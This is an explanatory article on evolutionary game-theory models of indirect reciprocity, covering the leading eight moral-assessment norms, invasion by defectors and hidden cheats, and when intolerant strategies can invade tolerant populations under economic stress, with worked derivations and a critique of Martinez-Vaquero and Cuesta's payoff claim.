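# Can intolerant strategies invade cooperative populations under indirect reciprocity, and why do some moral-assessment strategies resist them?

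## What are indirect reciprocity, moral assessment and intolerance?

Indirect reciprocity is an explanation of why people help strangers they will probably never meet again. Someone who helps earns a good reputation, and third parties help her because of it. For this to work, people need a moral rule for judging which acts earn a good reputation and which earn a bad one. Theorists have compared thousands of such rules using evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviours spread when they bring greater benefits than their rivals.

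Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2014), in *Spreading of intolerance under economic stress*, asked whether people who refuse all help to a visibly different group can invade a population that cooperates through indirect reciprocity. They can invade under six of the eight best-known cooperative strategies if help fails often enough or brings too little benefit for its cost. The other two strategies prevent them from invading a fully tolerant population, whatever the model's parameters.

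### The donation game and the two parts of a strategy

The models start from the donation game, in which two people meet, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can give the recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to herself, or she can refuse, in which case neither gains or loses anything. Suppose *b* is 2 and *c* is 1. If two people each help the other once, both end up ahead by 1. But a donor who considers only the current meeting does better to refuse, since she would lose 1 by helping and gain nothing.

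In direct reciprocity, the same two people meet repeatedly, so the recipient can return the donor's help. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta rule this out by assuming an infinitely large population in which pairs form at random. Two people almost never meet twice, so any return for helping has to come from someone else.

Under indirect reciprocity, people use reputations to decide whether to help. Each person is either good or bad in the eyes of the others. Everyone observes every donor and updates their opinion of her after she acts. A strategy consists of an action rule and an assessment rule. The action rule specifies whether a donor helps, given her own reputation and the recipient's. Each of the two reputations can be good or bad, so the rule has four entries. The assessment rule specifies whether an observer then considers the donor good or bad, given her earlier reputation, the recipient's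 reputation and whether she helped, so it has eight entries. Each entry can take two values, which gives 2⁴ = 16 action rules, 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules, and 16 × 256 = 4,096 strategies.

These are third-order strategies, because an observer judges a donor on three facts: the act, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own reputation. A first-order rule uses only the act, so help is good and refusal is bad. Podder, Righi and Takács (2021), in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, explain that under this rule, called image scoring, a person who refuses to help a known defector gets the same bad reputation as the defector, and others then refuse to help her too. Second-order rules fix this by also considering the recipient's reputation. Third-order rules add the donor's reputation, so an observer can excuse a refusal by someone in good standing but condemn the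 same refusal by someone who was already bad. Both of the strategies that resist invasion by intolerant ones depend on knowing the donor's reputation.

"Good" and "bad" are only labels here. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013), in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, point out that every strategy has a mirror image with the two labels swapped, and that swapping them doesn't change the results. To choose one strategy from each pair, they use a measure of coherence, which is high when people do what they would themselves praise and avoid what they would condemn.

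### The leading eight

In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all 4,096 cases for strategies that sustain cooperation and that no rival strategy can invade. They found eight, which have since been called the leading eight. Researchers label them either L1 to L8, with names for several of them, or Ia to IIIb. The second scheme, from Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, sorts the strategies into three groups.

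Each cell in the table below gives the donor's prescribed act, followed by two letters for her new reputation, the first if she helps and the second if she refuses. G means good and B means bad.

| Strategy | Other name | Good donor, good recipient | Good donor, bad recipient | Bad donor, good recipient | Bad donor, bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | L1 (Standing) | help; G / B | refuse; G / G | help; G / B | help; G / B |
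| Ib | L2 (Consistent Standing) | help; G / B | refuse; B / G | help; G / B | help; G / B |
| IIa | L3 (Simple Standing) | help; G / B | refuse; G / G | help; G / B | refuse; G / G |
| IIb | L4 | help; G / B | refuse; G / G | help; G / B | refuse; B / G |
| IIc | L5 | help; G / B | refuse; B / G | help; G / B | refuse; G / G |
| IId | L6 (Stern Judging) | help; G / B | refuse; B / G | help; G / B | refuse; B / G |
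| IIIa | L7 (Staying) | help; G / B | refuse; G / G | help; G / B | refuse; B / B |
| IIIb | L8 (Judging) | help; G / B | refuse; B / G | help; G / B | refuse; B / B |

The eight strategies in the table share several rules. Good people help each other and stay good. Anyone who refuses to help a good person is considered bad afterwards. A good person can refuse to help a bad one and stay good, and a bad person who helps a good one becomes good again.

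Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, show why these entries must be as they are. They calculate the value of a good reputation, which is the difference in long-run payoff between a person who starts out good and one who starts out bad. For the leading eight, this value is exactly *b* when errors are very rare. Nearly everyone is then good, so a bad person can regain a good reputation the next time she is a donor. She is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each meeting, so she misses one benefit on average while she waits.

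A donor should therefore pay *c* only where helping leaves her good and refusing would leave her bad. In that case she gives up *c* and keeps something worth *b*. The rest follows:

- Refusing a good recipient must ruin the donor's name, or nobody would pay to help.
- Good people must refuse bad ones, because otherwise a good name would buy nothing.
- That refusal must leave the donor good, and helping a good person must restore a bad donor, or the population would not drift back to general good standing after a mistake.

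Glynatsi and colleagues also recover a second family of sixteen cooperative strategies, in which a bad donor regains a good reputation by *refusing* to help a good recipient. These strategies need *b* to be more than twice *c*, whereas the leading eight need only that *b* exceed *c*.

Three verdicts remain open: on a good donor who helps a bad recipient, on a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and on a bad donor who refuses to help one. Each verdict can be good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 strategies. The prescribed act in the last column follows from the verdicts beside it, so it does not add to this count. A bad donor helps a bad recipient only if helping would restore her good reputation and refusing would not.

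Under half the strategies in each group (Ia, IIa, IIb and IIIa), a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good, while under the other half (Ib, IIc, IId and IIIb) she becomes bad. Good donors who follow any of these strategies never help bad recipients, so this difference doesn't matter in a population where everyone shares the same strategy and the same opinions.

What separates the groups is the last column, where a bad donor meets a bad recipient:

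- **Group I** (Ia, Ib): she helps, and observers judge her good for it. If she refuses, she stays bad.
- **Group II** (IIa to IId): she refuses, and observers judge her good for refusing.
- **Group III** (IIIa, IIIb): she refuses and stays bad. Helping would not have changed that.

Under Group III, a bad person can become good again only by helping someone good. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta think this is why the group resists invasion by intolerant strategies.

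Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) studied Stern Judging in *Stern-Judging*. Under this norm, a donor becomes good by helping a good person or refusing to help a bad one, and bad by doing the reverse. The donor's previous reputation doesn't affect the judgment, so Stern Judging needs only second-order information even though it appears in a third-order table. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) proposed Staying in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*. Under Staying, observers don't judge a donor whose recipient is bad, so her reputation stays the same. Judging differs from Staying only in that a good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad.

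### Failed help

If everyone followed one of these strategies perfectly, everyone would be good and the last column would never matter. Bad reputations arise because help sometimes fails. The action error, written ε, is the probability that a donor who means to help fails to do so. A donor who means to refuse always does. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta interpret ε mainly as scarcity, where the donor is willing to help but lacks the resources to cover *c*. They therefore treat a high ε, like a low ratio of *b* to *c*, as economic stress. Observers cannot see why a donor didn't help, so a donor who lacks the resources gets the same verdict as a selfish one who refuses.

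The size of ε decides how often the groups have occasion to differ. Let *g* be the share of good people once reputations have settled. Write P(GB) for the probability that observers judge a good donor good after she meets a bad recipient, and likewise for the other three situations. Each of these probabilities is (1 − ε) times the verdict on the prescribed act plus ε times the verdict on refusal, where a good verdict counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. Then *g* must satisfy

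*g* = *g*² P(GG) + *g*(1 − *g*) [P(GB) + P(BG)] + (1 − *g*)² P(BB).

For all eight strategies, P(GG) and P(BG) are 1 − ε, and P(GB) is 1. P(BB) is 1 − ε in Group I, 1 in Group II and 0 in Group III. Solving the equation gives *g* = 1/(1 + ε) for Group II and *g* = 1 − ε for Group III. For Group I, *g* is the positive root of ε*g*² + (1 − ε)*g* = 1 − ε.

| | Good people, ε = 0.1 | Bad meets bad, ε = 0.1 | Good people, ε = 0.5 | Bad meets bad, ε = 0.5 |
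|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 90.8% | 0.8% | 62% | 15% |
| Group II | 90.9% | 0.8% | 67% | 11% |
| Group III | 90% | 1% | 50% | 25% |

When one attempt in ten fails, the groups are almost impossible to tell apart, and the situation in which they differ arises in about one meeting in a hundred. That rises to between a tenth and a quarter of meetings when half of all attempts fail. At that failure rate, Group III's severity also leaves fewer people in good standing than there are under either of the other two groups.

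A second kind of mistake is the assessment error. With probability μ, observers give a donor the opposite of the reputation that the rule prescribes. In the 2014 model, everyone sees every act and nobody makes this error, so people with the same assessment rule always agree about everybody.

### Invasion and evolutionary stability

Once reputations have settled, each person's long-run average payoff is *b* times the probability that others help her when she is the recipient, minus *c* times the probability that she helps when she is the donor. Suppose a few people, the mutants, switch to another strategy while everyone else, the residents, keeps the old one. Mutants are so rare that they meet only residents. If a mutant's payoff is higher than that of the residents she would replace, others have reason to copy her and her strategy invades, meaning that it begins to spread. A strategy is evolutionarily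 stable if a population that uses it resists every rare mutant.

"Invasion" refers only to the beginning of the process. A successful invader might then replace the residents or coexist with them, and Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta do not try to determine which.

Whether a strategy counts as stable depends on which mutants it is tested against. Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested strategies against mutants with different action rules but the same assessment rule, so everyone judged alike. In 2013 Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta let the mutants' assessment rules differ as well. This gave more than 15 million pairs of strategies, too many to check individually, so they first found the strategies that resist all rivals with the same assessment rule and then tested only those against the remaining rivals. All of them resisted these rivals too. They included the leading eight in every setting tried, with action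 errors from 0.001 to 0.1 and ratios of *b* to *c* from 1.2 to 3. Outside that range, unconditional defectors, who never help anyone, can invade the six strategies of Groups I and II if ε is high enough.

### Tolerant and intolerant individuals

The mutants described so far could not tell one kind of person from another. The 2014 model gives everyone one of two visible labels, A or B, which might stand for religion, skin colour or political ideas. The labels divide the population into two subpopulations, and *y* is the share of people labelled A. Both subpopulations start with the same strategy, which is one of the leading eight.

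A tolerant individual ignores the labels, both when she acts and when she judges. An intolerant individual follows the same strategy with four exceptions:

1. She never helps a member of the other subpopulation.
2. She judges donors from the other subpopulation bad, whatever they do.
3. She judges a donor from her own subpopulation good if he does not help someone from the other.
4. She judges a donor from her own subpopulation bad if he does help someone from the other.

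Suppose Anna, a member of A in good standing, helps Bruno, a member of B whom tolerant people consider good. Two other members of A are watching. Tom, who is tolerant, sees one good person help another and still considers Anna good. Ines is intolerant, and by the fourth rule she now considers Anna bad. Later, Ines has the chance to help Anna but refuses, since she thinks Anna is a bad person who deserves nothing. Ines thinks no worse of herself for refusing, but Tom sees her refuse to help a good person and judges her bad. If Anna had wanted to help Bruno but lacked the means, Tom would have judged Anna bad and Ines would have judged her good.

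Ines keeps helping the members of A she thinks well of, and they can keep helping her, so she is not an unconditional defector. Martinez-Vaquero (2023), in *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations*, also distinguishes intolerance from favouritism towards one's own group, the other common form of discrimination. Ines's rules don't require her to be kinder to members of A as such, although the third rule gives them an easy way to earn her good opinion.

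Psychologists use "intolerance" more broadly. *The Psychology of Intolerance* distinguishes three meanings, one of which is a closed-minded antipathy towards a group of people. The model's version is closest to that one, though it includes only refusals and moral judgments, not feelings.

Intolerance here means condemning people for their identity rather than their actions. Ines condemns Bruno for being a B, whereas a strict observer condemns him for something he did and would condemn Anna for the same thing. Everyday speech uses "intolerance" for both, and some of the research also uses the word's other sense. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, call an institution's leniency towards anti-social behaviour "tolerance". The difference matters because Group III, which keeps people like Ines out, is the group Podder and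 colleagues describe as the strictest of the three.

Strictness also has more than one meaning. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2024) calls a norm strict if it punishes a good person for helping a bad one, and generous if it does not. By that definition IIIb is strict and IIIa is generous, yet both resist intolerance, while Stern Judging is strict and allows intolerance to invade. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta write that societies with "a stricter ethics" resist intolerance better, but they mean societies where it is harder for a bad person to become good again.

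## When can unconditional defectors invade?

An unconditional defector avoids the cost *c* every time she is a donor, so she does better than the residents unless her bad reputation deprives her of help worth more than she saves. How much help she loses depends on the rule residents use to judge her, and the simplest rule protects them poorly.

### Image scoring and standing

Under image scoring, a player's reputation depends only on whether they help or refuse. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, tested this rule in computer simulations. Each player started with a score of zero, gained a point for helping and lost one for refusing. Players differed only in the lowest score they would still help. In one run, with 100 players and a benefit ten times the cost, after 166 generations everyone helped players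 with a score of zero or more. When Nowak and Sigmund added mutation, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. Players who helped everyone spread by chance among the discriminating players, defectors then exploited them, and discriminating players eventually drove the defectors back.

Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity when help sometimes fails. Brandt and Sigmund (2005) give a short derivation of this result in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*. Suppose a population contains defectors, unconditional helpers and discriminators, who help only people with a good score, and that everyone knows everyone's score. Let *z* be the share of discriminators and ε, again, the action error.

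After the first round, an unconditional helper pays (1 − ε)*c* more than a defector. She also receives (1 − ε)²*bz* more, because discriminators try to help her whenever her own last attempt succeeded. Her advantage over the defector is therefore

(1 − ε) [(1 − ε)*bz* − *c*].

A discriminator's advantage over the defector is the same quantity multiplied by *g*, the share of people with a good score, because she tries to help only them.

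If help never fails and there are no defectors, *g* is 1. Helpers and discriminators then do equally well in any proportion, so the population may happen to have enough discriminators to keep defectors out. Errors push *g* below 1, so the two types do equally well only where the advantage is zero, at *z* = *c*/[(1 − ε)*b*]. With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 56% discriminators. If there are more, unconditional helpers earn more than discriminators and spread until the share of discriminators falls to 56%. At that share, a defector earns as much as everyone else, so defectors can take over if the number of discriminators dips slightly by chance.

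Brandt and Sigmund find that this holds however many rounds people play, and also when discriminators distrust people they know nothing about. However, they find that a mixture of helpers and discriminators can keep defectors out if people learn more of the others' scores as they grow older. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, describes another solution, due to Berger, in which observers sample two of a person's past acts and tolerate a single refusal. Rules that look only at acts can therefore resist defectors, but they need additional conditions such as these.

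The weakness is that a discriminator who refuses to help a defector loses her own good reputation. Sigmund traces the solution to Sugden's 1986 idea of standing, under which a refusal should damage the donor's reputation only if the recipient was in good standing. *A tale of two defectors* shows that cooperation based on standing is evolutionarily stable even with errors. All of the leading eight strategies let a good donor refuse a bad recipient without losing her good reputation.

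### What a defector earns

A defector among residents who follow one of the leading eight strategies may still get some help. This is because some residents become bad when their attempts to help fail, and under six of the strategies she can benefit from their presence. How much help she gets depends on the share of good residents, *g*, given by the earlier equation, and on the probability that residents consider her good.

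In **Group II**, *g* = 1/(1 + ε). A defector refuses everyone. Observers judge her bad after she meets a good recipient and good after she meets a bad one, since refusing a bad recipient counts as good in this group even when the donor is bad. She is therefore good with probability 1 − *g* = ε*g*. Donors in this group try to help only good recipients, so a resident receives help with probability (1 − ε)*g* and a defector with probability (1 − ε)ε*g*, which is ε times as often.

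In **Group I**, *g* satisfies ε*g*² = (1 − ε)(1 − *g*). A bad donor never becomes good by refusing to help, so the defector becomes bad and stays bad. She still receives help, because bad residents help bad recipients in order to become good again. A share 1 − *g* of donors is bad, and their help succeeds with probability 1 − ε, so she receives help with probability (1 − ε)(1 − *g*), which equals ε*g*² by the equation above. Every donor tries to help a good resident, and bad donors also try to help a bad one, so a resident receives help with probability (1 − ε)[*g* + (1 − *g*)²]. The same equation reduces this to *g*². The defector again gets ε times as much help as a resident, although she gets it in a different way.

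**Group III.** Here *g* = 1 − ε, but the equation has a second solution, *g* = 0. Bad people can redeem themselves only by helping someone good, so if nobody is good, everyone stays bad. This state is unstable, since with even a few good people, the share of good people climbs back to 1 − ε.

A defector in Group III loses her good reputation the first time she refuses to help a good person, and no later refusal restores it. Nobody in this group helps a bad recipient, so her payoff is zero once reputations have settled.

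The payoffs now follow. A resident both gives and receives help, so she earns *b* − *c* times the probability of receiving it. In Groups I and II, the defector earns *b* times ε times that same probability. She therefore does better than the residents when *b*ε is greater than *b* − *c*, or equivalently when

*b*/*c* < 1/(1 − ε).

In Group III, defectors can invade only if (*b* − *c*)(1 − ε)² is negative, which means *b* is below *c*. Helping would then take more from the donor than it gives the recipient, so there would be no cooperation worth protecting. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta give both thresholds in their 2014 paper.

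The next table shows the payoffs for *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, counting one turn as donor and one as recipient.

| | Resident, ε = 0.3 | Defector, ε = 0.3 | Resident, ε = 0.5 | Defector, ε = 0.5 | Resident, ε = 0.6 | Defector, ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 0.571 | 0.342 | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.301 | 0.361 |
| Group II | 0.538 | 0.323 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Group III | 0.49 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

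When 30% of attempts to help fail (ε = 0.3), a Group II resident earns 0.538 and a defector earns 0.323, so nobody has reason to copy the defector. Their payoffs are equal at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.6, the resident earns 0.25 and the defector earns 0.30, so the defector can invade. The resident still gives up some payoff each time she helps, and her good reputation no longer brings in enough extra help to make up for it.

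Group III residents earn the lowest payoffs in every column. At ε = 0.6 they earn 0.16, roughly half of what a defector earns in Group II, yet defectors still cannot invade them. To invade, a mutant must earn more than the residents, and Group III residents give her nothing. A population's resistance to invasion is therefore a poor guide to how much its members earn.

Defectors can invade Groups I and II if attempts to help fail often enough, and the threshold rises with the ratio of benefit to cost. If the benefit is 1.2 times the cost, defectors can invade once more than 17% of attempts fail. The threshold is 33% for a ratio of 1.5, 50% for 2 and 67% for 3. Ordinary mishaps are therefore enough to let defectors invade when help is worth little more than its cost, but only severe scarcity is enough when it is worth several times its cost. These thresholds assume that observers never make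 assessment errors.

### Rivals with a different morality

A population that resists unconditional defectors might still be invaded by another of the 4,096 strategies. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013) tested for this. In all twelve combinations of error and benefit that they tried, a strategy resisted every rival that shared its assessment rule if and only if it resisted every rival with a different rule.

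This is less surprising than the size of the search suggests, because a rare mutant gets all her help from residents, who judge her by their own rule. Her private opinions affect only whom she chooses to help. Residents judge those choices by the reputations they themselves assign to recipients, so a mutant who assesses people differently is using information that has no bearing on how residents will treat her. If she cannot outperform the residents by using the reputations they assign, she cannot do so by using her own assessments.

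Glynatsi and colleagues assume that the community shares an assessment rule that no single mutant can change, so they test only rival action rules. The reasoning depends on residents agreeing about who is good, as they do in both models.

Defectors never invaded the leading eight in this search because the error rate was always below the threshold for invasion. Of the twelve settings, the least favorable to the residents had an error rate of 0.1 and a benefit of 1.2 times the cost. At that ratio, defectors can invade only if the error rate exceeds 0.167.

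For a benefit of twice the cost and an error of 0.01, they list 19 stable strategies, keeping the more coherent one of each mirror pair. They measure each strategy's payoff against what its followers would earn if every donor always tried to help:

| Stable strategies | Payoff as a share of that maximum |
|---|---|
| The leading eight | 99% |
| Three that do not excuse a good donor's refusal to help a bad recipient | 90–91% |
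| Six in which a bad donor cannot redeem herself by helping a good recipient | 83% |
| Two in which good people do not help each other | 25% |

The second row shows the effect of not excusing justified refusals. Under those three strategies, a good donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad whether she helps or refuses. Bad people therefore make the good donors who meet them bad, and those donors do the same to others. Although only one attempt in a hundred fails, solving the equation for *g* with these verdicts gives about 10% bad people, compared with about 1% under the leading eight. Image scoring has a similar problem, but these three strategies remain stable because a good donor has no reason to help a defector when helping would not protect her reputation, as it would under image scoring.

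Under all 19 strategies, observers condemn anyone who refuses to help a good person, and good people never help bad ones.

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's list of stable strategies includes none that always refuses to help. Ohtsuki and Iwasa had found that populations of pure defectors are stable. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta attribute the difference to assessment errors, which the earlier model included and theirs left out. It is therefore less certain whether defectors could keep a population they had taken over than whether they could invade it.

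Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta also counted the pairs of strategies in which each can invade the other, so that neither simply replaces its rival. They found 2,500 to 2,600 such pairs when the benefit of help was three times its cost, and 1,500 to 1,700 at the lower ratios. They conclude that a successful invader is less likely to dominate the population when the benefit of help is large relative to its cost.

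Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta also tested the effect of rumours by letting some mutants start out with wrong opinions of a few people. With a benefit of twice the cost and an error of 0.01, these misjudgements spread through the population under about 850 of the 4,096 strategies, but not under any of the stable ones.

### Cheating that nobody sees

The analysis so far assumes that everyone observes every act. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta dropped this assumption at the end of their 2013 paper. In their model, a cheat refuses to help regardless of what her action rule prescribes, and the others discover this with probability *p*. If they discover it, they judge her for refusing; otherwise, they judge her as though she had followed the rule.

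Take an honest population in which help almost never fails, so that nearly everyone is good. Each time a mutant cheats, she saves *c*. With probability *p* the others find out and she loses her good name, which is worth *b*. Cheating therefore costs her *pb* and gains her *c*, and the honest population holds when

*bp* > *c*.

If the recipient gains twice what the helper gives up, people must detect more than half of all acts of cheating to keep a cheating mutant from invading. This threshold doesn't depend on how often the mutant cheats, because its gains and losses from cheating both grow in proportion to that frequency.

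The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, under which animals evolve to help relatives if the benefit times the degree of relatedness exceeds the cost. Here the probability of discovery takes the place of relatedness. Nowak and Sigmund found a similar condition for image scoring in 1998, in which cooperation requires the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score to exceed *c*/*b*. Both conditions depend on how well information travels, but theirs concerns what donors know about recipients, while the later one concerns whether anyone notices a particular act.

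The same condition applies to all three groups, so Group III loses its special protection. Its severe rule has no effect on refusals that nobody judges. An unconditional defector gets no help in Group III when everybody sees her refuse. But if the others notice only 40% of her refusals, an honest Group III population helps her 60% of the time. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, she then earns 1.2 while the honest residents earn 1.

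Group III does better once some cheating has become normal. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta derive the probability of discovery above which a resident who cheats slightly more than the others loses by it. If residents already cheat in a fraction *q* of their turns as donors, that probability is *c*/[*b*(1 − *q*)] in Group II and *c*/[*cq* + *b*(1 − *q*)] in Group III. Group I has no such simple formula, but its equations are easy to solve numerically. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the required probabilities are:

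| Share of turns in which residents cheat | Group I | Group II | Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In every group, the more often people cheat, the larger the share of cheating they must detect to stop it from growing. If they detect 60%, an honest population is safe from invasion. But if cheating in a Group II population ever rises above one turn in six, people who cheat even more will do better than their neighbours, and cheating will grow through successive invasions until everyone defects. In Group III, the same happens once cheating rises above one turn in three.

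The last row of the table matches the earlier result for open defectors. When the others discover all cheating, a resident who cheats half the time looks the same as one whose help fails half the time, and defectors can enter Groups I and II at that failure rate. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta also find that action errors make cheating easier in those two groups but have little effect in Group III.

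The Yámana of Patagonia illustrate the danger. They shared food even with non-relatives and punished those who did not share. Yet reports describe people keeping food for themselves when they were unlikely to be found out, for instance when their prey was easy to hide.

Albert and Rusch (2013), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Golden Opportunities for Defection, and Inclusive Reputation*, reach a similar conclusion about opportunists, who behave like everyone else except when cheating is safe or unusually profitable. They tested a rule harsher than any of the leading eight, under which a person who once refuses to help a good recipient can never become good again, and opportunists could still invade. Their success can create new opportunities for profitable defection, which allow more opportunists to invade, until cooperation collapses. Albert and Rusch propose letting children inherit their parents'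 reputation, so that a successful opportunist's offspring start with a bad reputation and cannot succeed the same way.

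## When can intolerant individuals invade a tolerant population?

Intolerant individuals can invade under the six strategies of Groups I and II, most easily when they belong to a small subpopulation. Like unconditional defectors, they succeed because they gain more by refusing to help than they lose from their bad reputation.

### How the model works

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta start with the fully tolerant population described earlier and suppose that a few members of subpopulation A, which makes up a fraction *y* of the population, become intolerant. Because these mutants are rare, everyone they help or ask for help is a tolerant resident.

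The mutants can invade A if other members of A would gain by copying them. If members of B copied them instead, that would be an invasion of B, which needs a separate calculation. The model assumes that new kinds of mutants appear slowly enough for reputations to settle before the next kind arrives.

If *h* is the probability that a resident helps another resident, each of them earns (*b* − *c*)*h*. An intolerant mutant earns

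*br* − *cys*,

where *r* is the probability that a resident helps her and *s* is the probability that she helps a member of A when she meets one as a donor. The share *y* appears in the cost because she never helps anyone from B. She can invade if this payoff is higher than (*b* − *c*)*h*.

The share of good residents determines *h*, and the earlier equation for *g* gives that share. The other two probabilities are harder to find because *s* depends on what the mutant thinks of her own people and *r* depends on what the residents think of her.

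### Why the model tracks two opinions of each person

Suppose Ines, the intolerant member of A from the earlier example, meets Anna, who is also from A. Ines decides whether to help based on her own opinion of Anna, but the residents then judge Ines based on their opinion of Anna. If Ines considers Anna good and the residents consider Anna bad, Ines may help someone they think she should have refused. The calculation therefore requires both the number of members of A each side considers good and the number on whom the two sides agree.

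Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta therefore track combinations of opinions. Three sets of observers (residents of A, residents of B and the mutants) can each consider a person good or bad, which gives eight combinations. In a fully tolerant population all residents agree, so only four remain. Assessment errors would create more combinations, because even people with the same rule would disagree. In 2013 they gave this as their reason for leaving such errors out.

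The next table shows the four combinations under Stern Judging when 60% of attempts to help fail and A makes up 10% of the population. The percentages are shares of A's members.

| | Ines considers them good | Ines considers them bad |
|---|---|---|
| Residents consider them good | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| Residents consider them bad | 35.4% | 2.1% |

Ines and the residents disagree about more than six in ten members of A. These members mostly meet people from B, and whenever one of them meets a good person from B, Ines and the residents reach opposite verdicts about that member, as they did about Anna.

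Ines approves when help to B fails, so scarcity improves her opinion of her own subpopulation. If only 1% of attempts failed, members of A would help good people from B almost every time, and Ines would consider only 2% of her own subpopulation good. At a failure rate of 60%, she considers 71% of them good, because they are as tolerant as before but fail to help outsiders so often that many of them look loyal to her.

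### Results for Groups I and II

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta solved these equations numerically for each of the leading eight strategies and mapped the values of ε and *y* at which intolerant mutants can invade. They can invade under all six strategies in Groups I and II if ε is high enough or *b*/*c* is low enough. A smaller subpopulation is easier to invade.

The size of the subpopulation matters because it determines how often an intolerant person behaves differently from a defector. If A is tiny, nearly everyone Ines meets is from B, and she helps none of them. The residents see that she almost never helps and treat her accordingly, so her payoff is practically that of an unconditional defector. She can therefore invade under the same condition, when *b*/*c* is below 1/(1 − ε).

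If subpopulation A is larger, Ines meets more of her own people and helps those she approves of. Helping lowers her own payoff, and much of this help hardly improves her standing, because many of the people she approves of have a bad reputation among the residents.

### A worked example: Stern Judging

Stern Judging (IId) is simple enough to solve by hand. The formulas in this example follow from Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's equations, but their paper contains only the numerical maps.

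The share of good residents is 1/(1 + ε), as in all of Group II, so each resident earns (*b* − *c*)(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Ines helps the members of A she considers good, a share 2ε/[(1 + ε)(1 + ε*y*)] of the group. The residents also consider exactly half of these people good, as in the first column of the table above.

When Ines meets someone from B, she refuses to help, and the residents judge her good only if they consider that person bad, which has probability ε/(1 + ε). When she meets someone from A whom she approves of, she tries to help. Half the time the residents consider this person good, and successful help improves her reputation. Otherwise they consider the person bad, and under Stern Judging successful help damages it. These effects cancel, so her probability of being good is still ε/(1 + ε), the same as if she had refused everyone, whatever the size of her subpopulation.

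**What Ines earns.** She receives as much help as a defector but also pays for the help she gives. Her payoff is

[ε(1 − ε)/(1 + ε)] × [*b* − 2*cy*/(1 + ε*y*)].

This is higher than the residents' payoff when

*b*/*c* < (1 − ε*y*)/[(1 − ε)(1 + ε*y*)].

The right-hand side approaches 1/(1 − ε), the threshold for defectors, as *y* approaches 0, and 1/(1 + ε) as *y* approaches 1. The second limit is below 1, so intolerant individuals cannot invade a subpopulation that includes nearly everyone.

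The payoffs for *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and ε = 0.6 are:

| | Benefit from others' help | Cost of helping | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant resident | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unconditional defector | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Intolerant mutant, A is 10% of the population | 0.30 | 0.028 | 0.272 |
| Intolerant mutant, A is 20% of the population | 0.30 | 0.054 | 0.246 |
| Intolerant mutant, A is 50% of the population | 0.30 | 0.115 | 0.185 |

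An intolerant mutant does better than the residents if her subpopulation is 10% of the whole, but slightly worse if it is 20%. The advantage disappears at about 18.5%.

The limit differs among strategies within a group. Simple Standing (IIa) differs from Stern Judging only in that residents don't condemn anyone for helping a bad person. Residents never help people they consider bad, but Ines does, and under Simple Standing her reputation doesn't suffer for it. The same equations give a limit of one third of the population for Simple Standing, compared with 18.5% for Stern Judging. The more lenient rule leaves a larger minority open to invasion, although both strategies have the same threshold for defectors.

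### Do intolerant people do better than defectors?

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta state that intolerant strategies "obtain a higher payoff than AllD" (unconditional defection). They conclude that intolerance is more successful than AllD when a population contains distinguishable groups, because intolerant individuals are indistinguishable from residents of their own subpopulation.

The example contradicts this. A defector earns 0.30, and an intolerant mutant earns less at every subpopulation size shown. A short argument shows that this holds for all six strategies, not just Stern Judging, and does not depend on the numbers chosen.

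A good reputation is worth *b*(1 − ε) to someone deciding whether to earn one, because residents who intend to help her fail with probability ε. In Group II, this is the benefit she can expect in her next turn as a recipient. In Group I, bad residents also help bad people, so a good reputation makes less difference in any one turn. But someone who never helps also keeps it for longer, because she loses it only when she refuses a good person. These two effects cancel, so in both groups earning a good reputation at cost *c* is worthwhile only if *b*(1 − ε) is greater than *c*.

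If it is greater, the residents' strategy is the best response to other residents, so neither defectors nor intolerant mutants can invade. If it is smaller, the best response is never to help anyone. An intolerant mutant still helps some members of her own subpopulation, so she earns less than a defector. Intolerance can therefore invade only where defection can, and it is always less profitable than defection at that stage. The difference shrinks to zero only as her subpopulation becomes vanishingly small, because she then behaves like a defector.

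Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's argument might still apply once intolerant people are common enough to help and judge each other. But the payoffs in their paper are for a mutant who meets only tolerant residents, who see her refuse outsiders and judge her for it.

This weakens the model as an explanation of intolerance. Ines gains by not helping, and her hostility to B matters only because it makes her refuse more often. If intolerant and defecting mutants both appeared in a tolerant population under stress, people would have more reason to copy the defector. The model shows that hardship can make intolerance profitable, but not why people would become intolerant instead of simply selfish.

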